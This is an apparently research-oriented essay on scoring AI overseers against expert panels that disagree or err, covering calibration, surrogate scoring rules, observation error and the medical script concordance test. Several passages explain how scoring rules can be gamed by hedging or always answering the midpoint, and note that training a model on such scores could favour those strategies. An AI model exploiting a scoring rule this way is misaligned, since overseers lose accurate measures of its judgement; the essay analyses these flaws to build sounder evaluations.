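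### Calibration when experts disagree

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 60% probability happen about 60% of the time. The usual test, expected calibration error, groups questions by the probability the forecaster gave to the answer they thought most likely. For each group, it takes the gap between the average probability and the share of those answers that were correct, then averages the gaps across groups.

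On contested questions, an overseer's measured calibration against a majority-vote key depends on the size of the panel. Suppose an overseer reports a 60% probability of yes on a set of questions, and 60% of experts would say yes to each. If one expert sets the key, the answer is yes about 60% of the time, and the overseer looks perfectly calibrated. A very large panel would almost always have a majority for yes, so the same reports would look underconfident by about 40 points.

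Checking the reports against individual experts solves this part of the problem. Among the questions on which an overseer reports 60%, a randomly drawn expert should say yes 60% of the time, whatever the size of the panel. But an average over many questions can still hide large errors. Suppose that on half of the questions all experts would say yes, and on the other half 60% would. An overseer who reports 80% on every question is perfectly calibrated on average but 20 points off on each one. The squared gap detects these errors because it is 0.04 on every question, and errors in opposite directions don't cancel when it is averaged.

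The test also misses some errors when there are more than two answers. If a panel divides 60%, 10% and 30% over three answers and the overseer reports 60%, 30% and 10%, the calibration error is zero because only the 60% counts, but the KL divergence is 0.22. For this reason, *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) rejects expected calibration error for tasks on which people disagree. It compares each model's full distribution with the human one by KL divergence, and it analyses unanimous items separately from those with divided votes. Ordinary calibration tests still work on the unanimous items, because the answer key and the soft label are the same.

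## Scoring when experts are noisy witnesses to a true answer

A program either contains a security flaw or it doesn't, whatever a panel of experts thinks. On such questions, the experts are witnesses to a true answer, and each of them may be mistaken. The experimenter wants to know how well the overseer predicts the true answer, but can only compare the overseer's probabilities with the experts' reports.

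### The reward for hedging

Suppose the true answer is yes and each expert gets it wrong 20% of the time. On average, the experts then split as they did on the 4–1 question, so the expected Brier scores are the same. An overseer who knows the truth and reports 1.0 scores 0.20, while one who pretends to be less sure and reports 0.80 gets a better score of 0.16.

The Brier score is still proper here, but it rewards predicting the experts' answers instead of the truth. Adding experts doesn't help if they all have the same chance of error. Subtracting the panel's own disagreement doesn't help either, because the overseer who reports 1.0 still gets a penalty of 0.04, while the one who hedges gets 0.

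Experts may also make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Let e₁ be the chance that an expert says no when the truth is yes, and e₀ the chance that an expert says yes when the truth is no. An overseer who believes that yes has probability p gets the best expected score by reporting

p(1 − e₁) + (1 − p)e₀

With both error rates at 20%, this is 0.2 + 0.6p, so a belief of 0.90 becomes a report of 0.74. Suppose instead that the experts miss 30% of security flaws but raise false alarms on only 5% of sound programs. An overseer who is certain of a flaw should then report 0.70, and one who thinks a flaw is 50% likely should report 0.375. In both cases, the overseer scores better by understating the probability of a flaw, because the experts miss so many.

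Weather forecasters have the same difficulty because they check forecasts against instruments and eyewitness reports that contain errors. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, points out that proper rules can then favour worse forecasts of the truth, and that changes in observation quality can hide real changes in performance. In the example, if the experts' error rate falls from 20% to 10% while the overseer gets worse and reports 0.80 instead of 1.0, the overseer's expected score still improves from 0.20 to 0.10.

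### Correcting the score

If the experimenter knows the error rates, a correction can remove this bias. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, call the result a surrogate scoring rule. Let S₁ be the ordinary score for the overseer's report if the true answer is yes, and S₀ the score if it is no. The corrected score is R₁ when the expert says yes and R₀ when the expert says no:

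R₁ = [(1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

R₀ = [(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

The formulas come from requiring the corrected score to equal the true score on average, whichever answer is true. When the truth is yes, the expert says yes with probability 1 − e₁, so (1 − e₁)R₁ + e₁R₀ must equal S₁. When the truth is no, e₀R₁ + (1 − e₀)R₀ must equal S₀. The formulas above are the only solution to these two equations unless e₀ + e₁ = 1. They work with any proper rule, and the experimenter doesn't need to know how common yes answers are.

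With the Brier score and 20% errors, the corrected scores on a question whose true answer is yes are:

| Report | Expert says yes | Expert says no | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | −0.33 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 0.80 | −0.16 | 0.84 | 0.04 |

The expected scores are now exactly what the overseers would have received against the truth, and hedging no longer pays.

For a whole panel, averaging the corrected scores is equivalent to replacing the vote share v with an adjusted share, (v − e₀)/(1 − e₀ − e₁). If both error rates are 20%, a 3–2 vote for yes becomes 0.67, a 4–1 vote becomes 1 and a 5–0 vote becomes 1.33. Because the adjusted share can exceed 1, it is not a probability of correctness. It is too high on some questions and too low on others, and only the average over many questions is reliable, so a negative score on one question does not indicate a problem.

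### Observation error in weather forecasting

A forecaster who predicts a quantity such as temperature hedges against measurement error by widening the forecast. Suppose the true temperatures vary around their mean with a variance of 4, and the thermometer adds independent errors with a variance of 3, so the readings have a variance of 7. A forecaster who states the correct variance of 4 will look overconfident, because too many readings fall far from the mean. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (Bessac and Naveau, 2021) illustrates the effect with simulated data in which a perfect forecast seems too narrow.

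Ferro's error-corrected scores meet the same requirement as the surrogate rule: for every possible true value, the average corrected score must equal the score against that value. On yes/no questions, the two methods therefore give the same formulas. For a bell-shaped forecast and the log score, Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, write out Ferro's correction, which subtracts the variance of the measurement error from the squared gap between the reading and the forecast's mean. In the temperature example, it restores the right order:

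| Forecast | Expected log score against true values | Against readings | Against readings, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance 4 (correct) | 2.11 | 2.49 | 2.11 |
| Variance 7 (too wide) | 2.18 | 2.39 | 2.18 |

Bessac and Naveau treat the true value as a hidden quantity with a probability distribution. They update that distribution with the reading, then average the forecast's score over the updated distribution. On a yes/no question, this means scoring the overseer against the probability that the answer is correct, given the experts' votes, instead of against the vote share.

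Naveau and Bessac prove that the variance of their score is never larger than that of Ferro's corrected score. For the correct temperature forecast above, Ferro's score has more than nine times the variance of theirs. In simulations with 1,000 readings per sample, a test based on the uncorrected log score rejected perfect forecasts too often, while one based on Bessac and Naveau's score performed about as well as one using the true values. On a month of hourly wind speeds from a station in Wisconsin, their method also reduced the variance of the scores and brought their average closer to the ideal.

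But the proof that their average score is right assumes a fixed forecast, and an overseer's reports change from question to question. If the overseer knows things the panel doesn't, the method can reward more hedging than no correction would. Suppose yes and no are equally common and one expert, who errs 20% of the time, answers each question. When the truth is yes, the probability of correctness for yes is 0.80 if the expert says yes and 0.20 if the expert says no, which averages 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.68. An overseer who knows the answer is yes therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 0.68. With five independent experts, the best report rises to about 0.90. Ferro's correction avoids this problem because it is right for each true answer separately. That seems worth the extra variance when overseers may know more than the experts.

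A third approach adjusts the overseer's report and leaves the experts' answers unchanged. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) describes the general method, which makes an improper scoring rule proper. The experimenter finds the report that would get the best expected score if the overseer's stated beliefs were true, and scores that report instead. When the score is the absolute distance between a stated probability and a yes/no outcome, this method rounds every probability to 0 or 1, and the result is ordinary accuracy.

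When the readings contain measurement error, the experimenter would add that error to the forecast before comparing the two. On our yes/no question, this means converting each report p to 0.2 + 0.6p and then computing the usual Brier score. The honest report of 1.0 becomes 0.80 and has an expected score of 0.160, while the hedged report of 0.80 becomes 0.68 and has an expected score of 0.174.

With the Brier score and constant error rates, this method always ranks overseers on the same questions as the surrogate rule does, because it multiplies every difference between their scores by the same factor, (1 − e₀ − e₁)², or 0.36 here. However, the scores still include the experts' errors. The honest overseer's score would improve from 0.16 to 0.09 if the experts' error rate fell to 10%, so we can't use these scores to compare results from panels of different quality.

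### Finding the error rates

The most direct way to find the experts' error rates is to check their answers on questions with verified answers. *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment* takes the rates for weather observations from such gold-standard data or from expert opinion. Pocernich gives an example from aviation in *Incorporating measurement error in skill assessment*. Pilots report ice on their aircraft, and forecasters use the reports to check icing forecasts. To find out how often the pilots were wrong, Pocernich matched their reports with data from specially equipped research aircraft. He used the matching method that produced the most agreement, which may have made the pilots look more reliable than they were.

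Liu and Chen show that an experimenter can also estimate the rates without knowing a single true answer. The method needs at least three experts per question and uses how often they agree. Let p now be the share of questions whose true answer is yes. If the experts err independently, then:

- one expert says yes with probability p(1 − e₁) + (1 − p)e₀
- two experts both say yes with probability p(1 − e₁)² + (1 − p)e₀²
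- three experts all say yes with probability p(1 − e₁)³ + (1 − p)e₀³

The experimenter counts how often each of these happens and solves for p, e₀ and e₁. Suppose one expert says yes 38% of the time, two both say yes 22% of the time, and three all say yes 15.92% of the time. One solution is that 30% of the true answers are yes and the experts err 20% of the time.

The other solution is that 70% are yes and the experts are wrong 80% of the time. Both solutions produce the same votes. To choose between them, the experimenter needs to know whether yes or no is the more common true answer, or to assume that the experts do better than chance. Comparing four or more experts at a time would not help.

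Liu and Chen tested the full procedure on 14 datasets of forecasts and general-knowledge answers, on topics including geopolitics, state capitals and art prices. They scored each person against a randomly chosen peer, using error rates estimated from the peers' agreement, and compared the results with scores against the true answers. For both the Brier score and the log score, the correlation was above 0.8 on nine of the 14 datasets. The best of four other methods, which scores people against an exaggerated average of everyone's forecasts, reached that level on at most six. The surrogate scores were also better at identifying the most accurate forecasters.

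However, the surrogate scores made poor forecasters look better than they were. The surrogate score rose by only about 0.8 points for each point of true score, so someone with a true Brier score of 0.50 would typically get about 0.40. Shared mistakes are a likely reason, since people who make the same mistake agree with each other. The datasets also had more answers per question than expert panels usually do, and even the smallest averaged 18.

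### When the assumptions fail

The surrogate rule requires accurate error rates for the experts. Suppose they err 20% of the time but the experimenter assumes 10%. On a question whose answer is yes, an overseer who reports 1.0 has an expected score of 0.125, and one who reports 0.80 has 0.115. Lower scores are better, so hedging still helps. If the experimenter assumes 30%, the rule overcorrects and rewards exaggeration. Any overseer who is more than about 83% sure gets the best expected score by reporting certainty.

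Estimating the rates from agreement can produce this kind of error. In the earlier example, one question in eight is misleading, and experts get those questions wrong 90% of the time instead of 10%, so they err 20% of the time overall. But the three equations can't distinguish a misleading yes question from an ordinary no question, because the experts vote the same way on both. The estimated error rate is therefore 10%, however many experts and questions there are. An overseer who knows that the answer is yes would then score best by reporting 0.875, the chance that the question is not misleading.

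Even with the right error rates, the correction works only if the overseer's mistakes are unrelated to the experts' once the true answer is fixed. Suppose Overseer G always gives the true answer with complete certainty, while Overseer H shares the expert's misconceptions and always gives the expert's answer with complete certainty. If the expert errs 20% of the time, G's true Brier score is 0 and H's is 0.20. After correction, G's expected score is still 0, but H scores −0.33 on every question and seems much better. A true Brier score can't be negative, so an average clearly below zero is a warning that the overseer and the experts share errors. Milder overlap would give no such warning. Shared errors are a serious concern for AI overseers, which may have learned from the same textbooks as the panel.

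The correction also assumes that the error rates are the same on every question. Suppose the true answer is always yes, and the experts err 5% of the time on the easy half of a test and 35% on the hard half. The experimenter uses the average, 20%, for every question. An overseer who always reports 1.0 gets the correct expected score of 0, because the correction's errors on the two halves cancel out. But one who reports 1.0 on the easy questions and 0.75 on the hard ones gets −0.031, which is better than 0, although the true score is 0.031. The correction is too weak on the hard questions, so it rewards overseers for being less confident where the experts err more often.

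Liu and Chen defend constant rates as an approximation. An experimenter could instead estimate separate rates for different kinds of question, but each estimate would rest on fewer questions. The experimenter should also group questions by something other than the votes, such as subject or program length, because grouping them by how the panel split would select for the panel's chance errors.

### The price in variance

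The correction removes bias by magnifying the experts' votes, and their noise grows with them. If an expert says yes with probability r, the variance of the corrected score is

r(1 − r)(S₁ − S₀)² / (1 − e₀ − e₁)²

Liu and Chen's version of this formula has an extra factor of 2, which appears to be a mistake. As the two error rates approach one half, the denominator approaches zero. The table shows how this affects the corrected Brier score of an overseer who knows the answer and reports it with certainty. The last column gives the number of independent expert answers needed to reduce the standard error of the average to 0.05.

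| Experts' error rate | Standard deviation for one answer | Answers needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.38 | 57 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 178 |
| 30% | 1.15 | 525 |
| 40% | 2.45 | 2,400 |
| 45% | 4.97 | 9,900 |

With a panel of five, a standard error of 0.05 requires 36 questions if the experts' error rate is 20%, and 480 if it is 40%. That standard error is still fairly coarse, since an overseer who always reports 50% has a Brier score of only 0.25. The correction is therefore practical when experts are usually right, but requires many more questions when they find the questions difficult. At an error rate of 50%, the experts' answers are unrelated to the truth, and the corrected score is undefined.

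## Partial credit on contested items: the record from medical examinations

Correcting for experts' errors makes sense only if each question has a true answer. The script concordance test, an examination for doctors and medical students, is designed for questions that have no single correct answer. Examinees get credit for agreeing with any member of a divided panel. Medical schools have used the test since the late 1990s, so there is a long record of how this kind of scoring works and how people could exploit it.

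### How the test works

*Script concordance testing* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2013), a guide for examiners, gives the example of a 58-year-old woman who has had bouts of vertigo for two weeks and feels well between them. The examinee reads a hypothesis, benign paroxysmal positional vertigo, and then a new finding, that the bouts last 30 minutes, and rates the finding's effect on the hypothesis on a five-point scale. A rating of +2 means that the finding makes the diagnosis almost certain, +1 that it supports the diagnosis, 0 that it makes no difference, −1 that it counts against the diagnosis, and −2 that it practically rules out the diagnosis.

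In other questions, examinees judge whether a finding makes a scan or a treatment more or less appropriate. The cases leave out information to imitate the uncertainty of real practice. Examinees don't have to think of the hypothesis or decide what to look for, so the test covers only the interpretation of evidence. A typical exam has about 25 cases with three questions each and takes around an hour.

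For an important exam, the guide recommends a panel of 15 to 20 clinicians, who answer the same questions independently. Examiners then apply aggregate scoring, which divides the number of panelists who chose each answer by the number who chose the most common one. *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing* (Wan, Tor and Hudson, 2020) gives the example of a panel of ten in which seven chose +2, two chose +1 and one chose 0. An examinee gets 7/7 = 1 for answering +2, 2/7 = 0.29 for +1, 1/7 = 0.14 for 0, and no credit for the other two answers.

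### The argument for partial credit

The first of the argument's three steps is that experienced clinicians interpret the same finding differently. According to script theory, which the test's designers took from cognitive psychology, doctors store what they know about each disease in an "illness script", a network of typical signs, causes and consequences. Experience reshapes these scripts, and no two doctors have the same experience.

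The second step is that the differences are legitimate. Lubarsky and colleagues treat the plurality answer as the "gold standard" and the other experts' answers as differences of interpretation that may still be clinically valuable. The third step is that an examinee who agrees with the panel must be good at interpreting evidence. *Script Concordance Tests* describes this step as an inference, in which high agreement is taken to mean that the examinee uses the information as well as possible.

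Nobody disputes the first step, that experts give different answers. The second step is harder to defend, because a vote for +1 looks the same whether it reflects a reasonable interpretation or a misread question. Examiners assume it reflects a reasonable interpretation. The main evidence for the third step is that scores consistently rise with training. The rise shows that the test measures something doctors acquire, but general medical knowledge would produce the same pattern.

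Wan and colleagues tested the third step more directly. They had 209 medical students explain each answer in writing and compared the explanations with the experts' reasoning. Sound reasoning supported 696 of the 700 answers that earned partial credit and 1,673 of the 1,679 that earned full credit. Of the 315 answers that earned nothing, 312 rested on faulty reasoning. But only one researcher classified the explanations, the standard was again the experts' own reasoning, and the test was a practice exercise that gave students little reason to game it. Wan and colleagues had also changed or dropped every question on which the panel split into two camps or scattered across the scale, the questions where partial credit is hardest to justify.

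Some examiners make a weaker claim about the scores. *Pain Management in Older Adults* describes them as measures of agreement with aggregated expert opinion, not with an external standard. This interpretation doesn't require the second and third steps, but it also means a high score no longer shows that an examinee is competent.

### Does partial credit improve the test?

If minority votes contain useful information, scoring that includes them should separate good examinees from poor ones better than a single key does. Charlin, Desaulniers and colleagues compared aggregate scoring with a consensus method in 2002. The 2013 guide cites that study and a later one as evidence that variation among the panel's answers is a key factor in how well the test distinguishes between examinees.

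Bland, Kreiter and Gordon (2005), in *The psychometric properties of five scoring methods*, found less benefit. They gave 85 examinees a test on kidney disease, built the answer key from eight experts' responses, and scored the test in five ways. Two of the four alternatives did as well as the traditional method. One of these two gave examinees three choices and accepted a single best answer. Scores from all five methods correlated highly with each other and tracked examinees' experience about equally well.

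*Validation of undergraduate medical student script concordance test (SCT) scores* (Goos, Schubach and colleagues, 2016) compared five scoring methods on a surgical test with 52 questions, 56 students and a panel of 16 surgeons. One method bases credit on how far an answer is from the panel's most common answer on the scale, and another on how far it is from the panel's mean. The table applies each method to the 7–2–1 panel, whose mean is 1.6. The last column gives each method's reliability in the study, measured by Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when an exam's questions rank the examinees more consistently.

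| Scoring method | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aggregate | 1 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Distance from plurality answer | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Distance from mean | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Average of the first two rows | 1 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Single key | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |

The single key did worst here and also separated students from surgeons least clearly. With the surgeons' average set to 80 and their standard deviation to 5, the students averaged 63.9 under aggregate scoring and 71.2 under the single key.

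Different scales may explain the apparent conflict between the two studies. Goos and colleagues kept all five points on the scale, so their single key gave no credit to a student who answered +1 when most surgeons had said +2. The successful single key in the earlier study had only three choices, which probably removed most of these near misses. Much of the benefit of partial credit on a five-point scale may come from reducing the penalty for small differences in how people use the scale, which a coarser scale also does.

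### What dividing by the plurality vote does

Aggregate scoring is expected accuracy divided by the plurality answer's share. On the 7–2–1 question, the three answers would score 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 under expected accuracy. Dividing by 0.70 turns these into 1, 0.29 and 0.14.

Aggregate scoring gives the most popular answer full marks, so a perfect score is possible on every question, but it also raises the score of someone who knows nothing. On a yes/no question that splits a panel 3–2, the majority answer earns 1 and the minority answer 2/3, so a coin flip earns 0.83 on average. Under expected accuracy, the two answers earn their vote shares, 0.60 and 0.40, and a coin flip averages 0.50. In general, if the majority answer to a yes/no question has a share s of the votes, a coin flip averages 1/(2s) under aggregate scoring.

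| Panel's vote | Majority answer | Minority answer | Coin flip | Coin flip under expected accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5–0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4–1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 3–2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

If every question has the same split, the division multiplies all scores by the same number and can't change a ranking. The ranking can change when overseers answer different questions. An overseer who flips a coin on 3–2 questions scores 0.83, while one who correctly answers 80% of unanimous questions scores 0.80. Under expected accuracy they would score 0.50 and 0.80. An overseer who may choose which questions to answer could therefore get a high score by guessing on the ones that divide experts.

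When everyone answers the same mixture of questions, the division also gives contested questions more influence. Under expected accuracy, five minority answers on 3–2 questions lose as much credit as one answer that contradicts a unanimous panel. Under aggregate scoring, three minority answers lose that much. A small panel's majority is most likely to be due to chance on these contested questions.

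On a five-point scale, a random guesser earns 1/(5s) on average, compared with 0.20 under expected accuracy. Here s is the plurality answer's share of the panel's votes. Simulated guessers scored between 35.8% and 42.6% on the three exams described below, so s was typically about half or slightly more.

### The case against aggregate scoring

In *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores* (2013), the medical educators Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage argued that examiners should stop using the method. They reviewed the published research, reanalysed an earlier exam and identified three problems.

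The first is that aggregate scoring makes the key logically inconsistent. If four of ten experts say a finding has no effect on a diagnosis, three say +1 and three say +2, "no effect" earns full credit, although six of the ten think the finding makes the diagnosis more likely. Answers of +1 and +2 earn only 0.75 each. If five experts say +1, four say −1 and one says 0, an examinee who thinks the finding counts against the diagnosis (−1) gets 0.80, while one who takes the middle position (0) gets 0.20.

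The second problem is reliability. Studies of the test had generally relied on Cronbach's alpha and did not account for the chance that a different panel, or the same panel on another day, would produce a different key. Lineberry and colleagues therefore considered claims of acceptable reliability premature. Alpha can also be misleadingly high if some examinees habitually avoid the ends of the scale and the key rewards this, because they will do well on question after question and the exam will seem consistent.

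The third problem is that the key gives more credit on average to answers near the middle of the scale than to answers at the ends, partly because of how examiners choose questions. The 2013 guide advises that the best questions spread the panel's answers around one most popular answer, and that a question with a unanimous panel works no differently from ordinary multiple choice. A finding that nearly settles a diagnosis tends to produce agreement, so this preference probably removes questions on which +2 or −2 would be the best answer.

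In one radiation oncology exam, the plurality answer was +1 or −1 on 60% of the questions and +2 or −2 on only 16%. Suppose an examinee can tell which direction a finding points in but not how strongly, and that the best answer gets eight votes and its neighbour in the same direction gets five. Answering +1 or −1 then earns about 0.92 per question on average, and answering +2 or −2 earns about 0.70. An examinee who always avoids the extremes therefore scores about 0.22 more per question than one with the same medical knowledge who always chooses them.

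Lineberry and colleagues reanalysed one exam and found that examinees could have raised their scores drastically in this way. An examinee who chose the midpoint on every question would have outscored most of those who used the scale properly. They concluded that aggregate scoring "cannot be recommended".

The midpoint scores well because a minority of experts often choose it whichever way the majority leans. Suppose an examinee knows that a finding matters but has no idea in which direction. The 15 experts are equally likely to have split eight for +1, two for +2 and five for 0, or eight for −1, two for −2 and five for 0. Guessing +1 scores one point half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.50. Answering 0, which the examinee believes to be false, scores 5/8, or about 0.63, every time.

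Any method that credits minority votes on an ordered scale can reward an overseer for a noncommittal answer, whether or not it divides by the plurality vote. In the example, expected accuracy would also favour the midpoint, by 0.33 to 0.27, while a single key would give the midpoint no credit. Measuring distance on the scale can make the midpoint safer still, because it is never more than two steps from the plurality answer. In the radiation oncology exam, an examinee who always answered 0 would score 77% by distance from the plurality answer, compared with 52% under aggregate scoring.

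### Replies and remedies

The test's supporters replied in the same journal. In *Scoring the Script Concordance Test*, Lubarsky, Gagnon and Charlin (2013) wrote that scoring was "not a black and white issue". In *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018) checked the criticism against three published exams. They objected that the 2013 result came from one exam, the kidney test of Bland and colleagues, whose panel of eight was too small for stable scores. Each of the exams they used had at least 15 experts on its panel.

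| Exam | Real examinees | Always answering 0 | Random answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiation oncology | 59.3 | 52.2 | 35.8 |
| Neurology | 67.9 | 53.2 | 35.9 |
| General surgery | 68.1 | 51.7 | 42.6 |

Someone who chose the midpoint, 0, for every answer would have scored below the average examinee on all three exams, so the most striking claim from 2013 did not hold up. Lubarsky and colleagues still called the result a significant threat to the test's validity. With a pass mark two standard deviations below the mean, that person would have passed two of the exams.

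Always choosing the midpoint earned almost the same score each time, between 51.7 and 53.2, so whether it beat most examinees depended mostly on who took the exam. Most of the radiation oncology examinees were students, who averaged 51.6, slightly less than the strategy earned. The residents, doctors in specialist training, averaged 71.2.

There was no sign that anyone had used the strategy. Between 21% and 31% of real answers were 0, and experts chose 0 about as often as students did. This is more reassuring about medical students who have never seen the key than about AI overseers, because developers can train a model on its scores, and that training would favour the midpoint whether or not anyone intended it.

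Lubarsky and colleagues removed questions from the radiation oncology exam one at a time, choosing those whose plurality answer was 0. When fewer than 7% of the remaining questions had that answer, the midpoint strategy scored more than two standard deviations below the mean. Removing all of these questions lowered reliability only from 0.90 to 0.86. But the remedy has a serious drawback, which they acknowledge, because recognising that a finding is irrelevant is one of the skills the test is meant to measure. An examinee who knew about the rule could also stop considering 0 as an answer.

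Lubarsky and colleagues report that See, Tan and Lim (2014) found that examinees no longer gained by avoiding extreme answers if +2 or −2 was the panel's most common answer on half of the questions. That share is far higher than the 15% to 29% in the three exams above, and such questions are presumably difficult to write without making the panel unanimous.

A three-point scale would remove the choice between strong and weak answers. Lineberry and colleagues recommend one, according to *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review of specialist examinations in German-speaking countries. The 2018 study argues for keeping five points because simulated guessers scored higher with three, between 43.7% and 53.8%. However, it gives no three-point scores for the real examinees, and those would presumably be higher too. It would be better to compare the gap between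 guessers and examinees on each scale.

In 2011, Gagnon and colleagues tested two ways to improve the panel, both described in the 2013 guide. The first deletes answers more than two points from the plurality answer, such as a −2 where most experts said +1. The second removes panel members whose total scores are more than two standard deviations below the panel's average. With panels of more than 15 members, neither change had a significant effect on reliability, and according to the guide, the error from deviant answers is negligible.

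Deviant answers probably do little harm to the average score. If eight experts chose the plurality answer, a lone deviant vote is worth only 1/8 = 0.13. But an examinee who claims that a finding rules out a diagnosis still gets some credit when nearly every expert thinks it makes the diagnosis more likely. With a panel of five that votes 3–1–1, a deviant answer is worth 0.33. Oversight experiments often have panels of about that size, so the finding that deviant answers are harmless doesn't apply to them. Automatically deleting these answers isn't a complete solution, because the lone expert may have noticed something the others missed.

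Examiners also drop whole questions after the exam. On average they have dropped about a quarter, mostly because the panel's answers were too scattered or because strong examinees did no better on them than weak ones. This improves reliability, but the scores then measure performance on a selection of moderately contested questions, and an overseer's work won't be filtered that way.

### Language models on the same test

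In 2025, McCoy and colleagues turned the script concordance test into a benchmark for language models. It has 750 questions from ten datasets, nine of them previously unreleased, covering several specialties and countries. Each answer earned credit according to how many members of an expert panel had chosen it. The comparison group had 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 fully trained (attending) physicians, although not every dataset included human results.

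The preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, covered four models, and the version published in *NEJM AI* covered ten. The table combines the preprint's scores with the published version's scores, which are taken from *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, PcMED Project's summary for clinicians.

| Model | Preprint | Published version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.6% | 63.9% |
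| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.8% | |
| o1-preview | 58.5% | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | | 55.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.4% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | | 52.1% |

The models matched or beat the students on several of the exams but scored below senior residents and attending physicians. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so the scores are now most useful as evidence about the scoring method. Oddly, GPT-4o beat three models that were trained to reason at length before answering and usually did better on other medical tests.

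McCoy and colleagues traced much of the problem to the models "disproportionately favoring extreme belief shifts" on the scale, which the reasoning models were especially prone to do. The models also rarely rated irrelevant findings as irrelevant. About 30% of the questions contained such a red herring, McCoy told the student newspaper The Gateway (*Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*), and the models treated it as significant about 90% of the time. At those rates, a model would miss full credit on about 27% of the test.

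Overuse of +2 and −2 is the response style that aggregate scoring penalises in people, whatever they know. It may reflect real overconfidence, but it may also come from the wording of the scale. The 2013 guide labels +2 "certain or almost certain", while Wan and colleagues' version and a later description of this benchmark have "much more likely". A strong but inconclusive finding could reasonably be +2 under the second wording and +1 under the first. Treating an irrelevant finding as evidence is harder to explain this way, because 0 means much the same under either wording. Rescoring the answers on a three-point scale that records only direction would show how much of the gap between models and doctors comes from each habit.

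The benchmark also needs a baseline score for always answering 0, the midpoint of the scale. That strategy earned about 52% on the three exams in the 2018 study, and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 52.1% on this benchmark. The questions are different, so the match may be a coincidence, but readers who see only the model's score won't know that a fixed answer might do as well.

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks, including the 750 questions. It kept the same scoring rule, giving the most common expert answer full credit and the others a proportion of it. Its overall ranking combines these results with those of the other benchmarks, so it can't show whether newer models still favour the ends of the scale.

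Other projects have changed the panel instead. *ER-Reason* (2025), a benchmark based on emergency medicine, adapts the format but uses only three physicians, because the work requires specialised expertise and takes a lot of time. If a panel that small were used for aggregate scoring and its members all disagreed, each of their answers would earn full credit. Suppose half of all physicians would choose one answer and a quarter would choose each of two others. A random panel of three would then give three different answers about 19% of the time.

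*Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* replaces the experts with six language models, which set the key for a 32-question test written by ChatGPT-4o. This saves scarce specialists' time. But if those models favour extreme answers as McCoy's did, the key will too, and students who correctly say that a finding changes nothing will lose credit.

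## Telling legitimate disagreement from expert error

Medical examiners who give credit for minority answers assume that the minority had a good reason. Critics of soft labels object that some minority votes are mistakes, and that soft labels give credit for those too. Whether the objection holds for a particular question depends on why the panel split, which the votes don't show.

### Four reasons for the same vote

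Suppose an AI system answers four questions, and a panel of five experts judges whether each answer is right. Each time, three say yes and two say no.

- The AI states that 250 milligrams is 0.25 grams. This is right, but two experts misread the unit.
- A machine costs $1,000 and loses 10% of its remaining value each year. The AI puts its value after two years at $800. The right figure is $810, but three experts make the AI's mistake and subtract $100 twice.
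- On Wednesday the 2nd, a user asks for the date of "next Friday", and the AI answers the 11th. Some people would mean the 4th.
- The AI judges from a photograph that a mole is harmless. Only a biopsy could settle the question, and 60% of moles that look like this one are harmless.

(Mistakes like the second one do happen. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes answer keys that treat depreciation and percentage growth as if they followed a straight line.)

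The soft label is 60% yes in all four cases. The table shows what the best verdict on each answer would earn.

| Why the panel split | Best verdict | Expected accuracy | Average Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two experts slipped | certainly yes | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Three experts share a misconception | certainly no | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| The question is ambiguous | yes or no, depending on the reading | 0.60 or 0.40 | 0.40 or 0.60 |
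| The evidence does not settle it | yes, with 60% confidence | 0.60 | 0.24 |

The mole question is the only one where the best verdict also gets the best possible Brier score. An overseer who reports 60% on all four questions scores 0.24 on each without needing any subject knowledge. On the machine question, an overseer who finds the AI's mistake has an expected accuracy of 0.40, while one who shares the panel's misconception has 0.60.

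Soft labels do hide expert mistakes, but a majority-vote key does worse on the machine question, where it gives the wrong overseer full marks and the right one nothing. The soft label reduces the wrong overseer's lead from a full point to 0.20. The majority-vote key does better on the milligrams question, because the majority outvotes the two slips and the right overseer gets full credit. Which standard hides more mistakes depends on whether slips or shared misconceptions are more common on the test, and nobody can tell that from the votes.

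More votes reduce the effect of slips. If each expert slips on 10% of yes/no questions, a panel of five will split 3–2 on about 8% of clear ones, so a test with 500 clear questions would contain about 40 that look contested. As independent experts join the panel, the split on these questions moves towards 90/10. Experts can stay divided on the other three questions however many vote. A large panel removes what Stutz and colleagues call annotation uncertainty, but a misconception held by 60% of the profession would then look like inherent uncertainty.

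### Asking people to judge their own answers later

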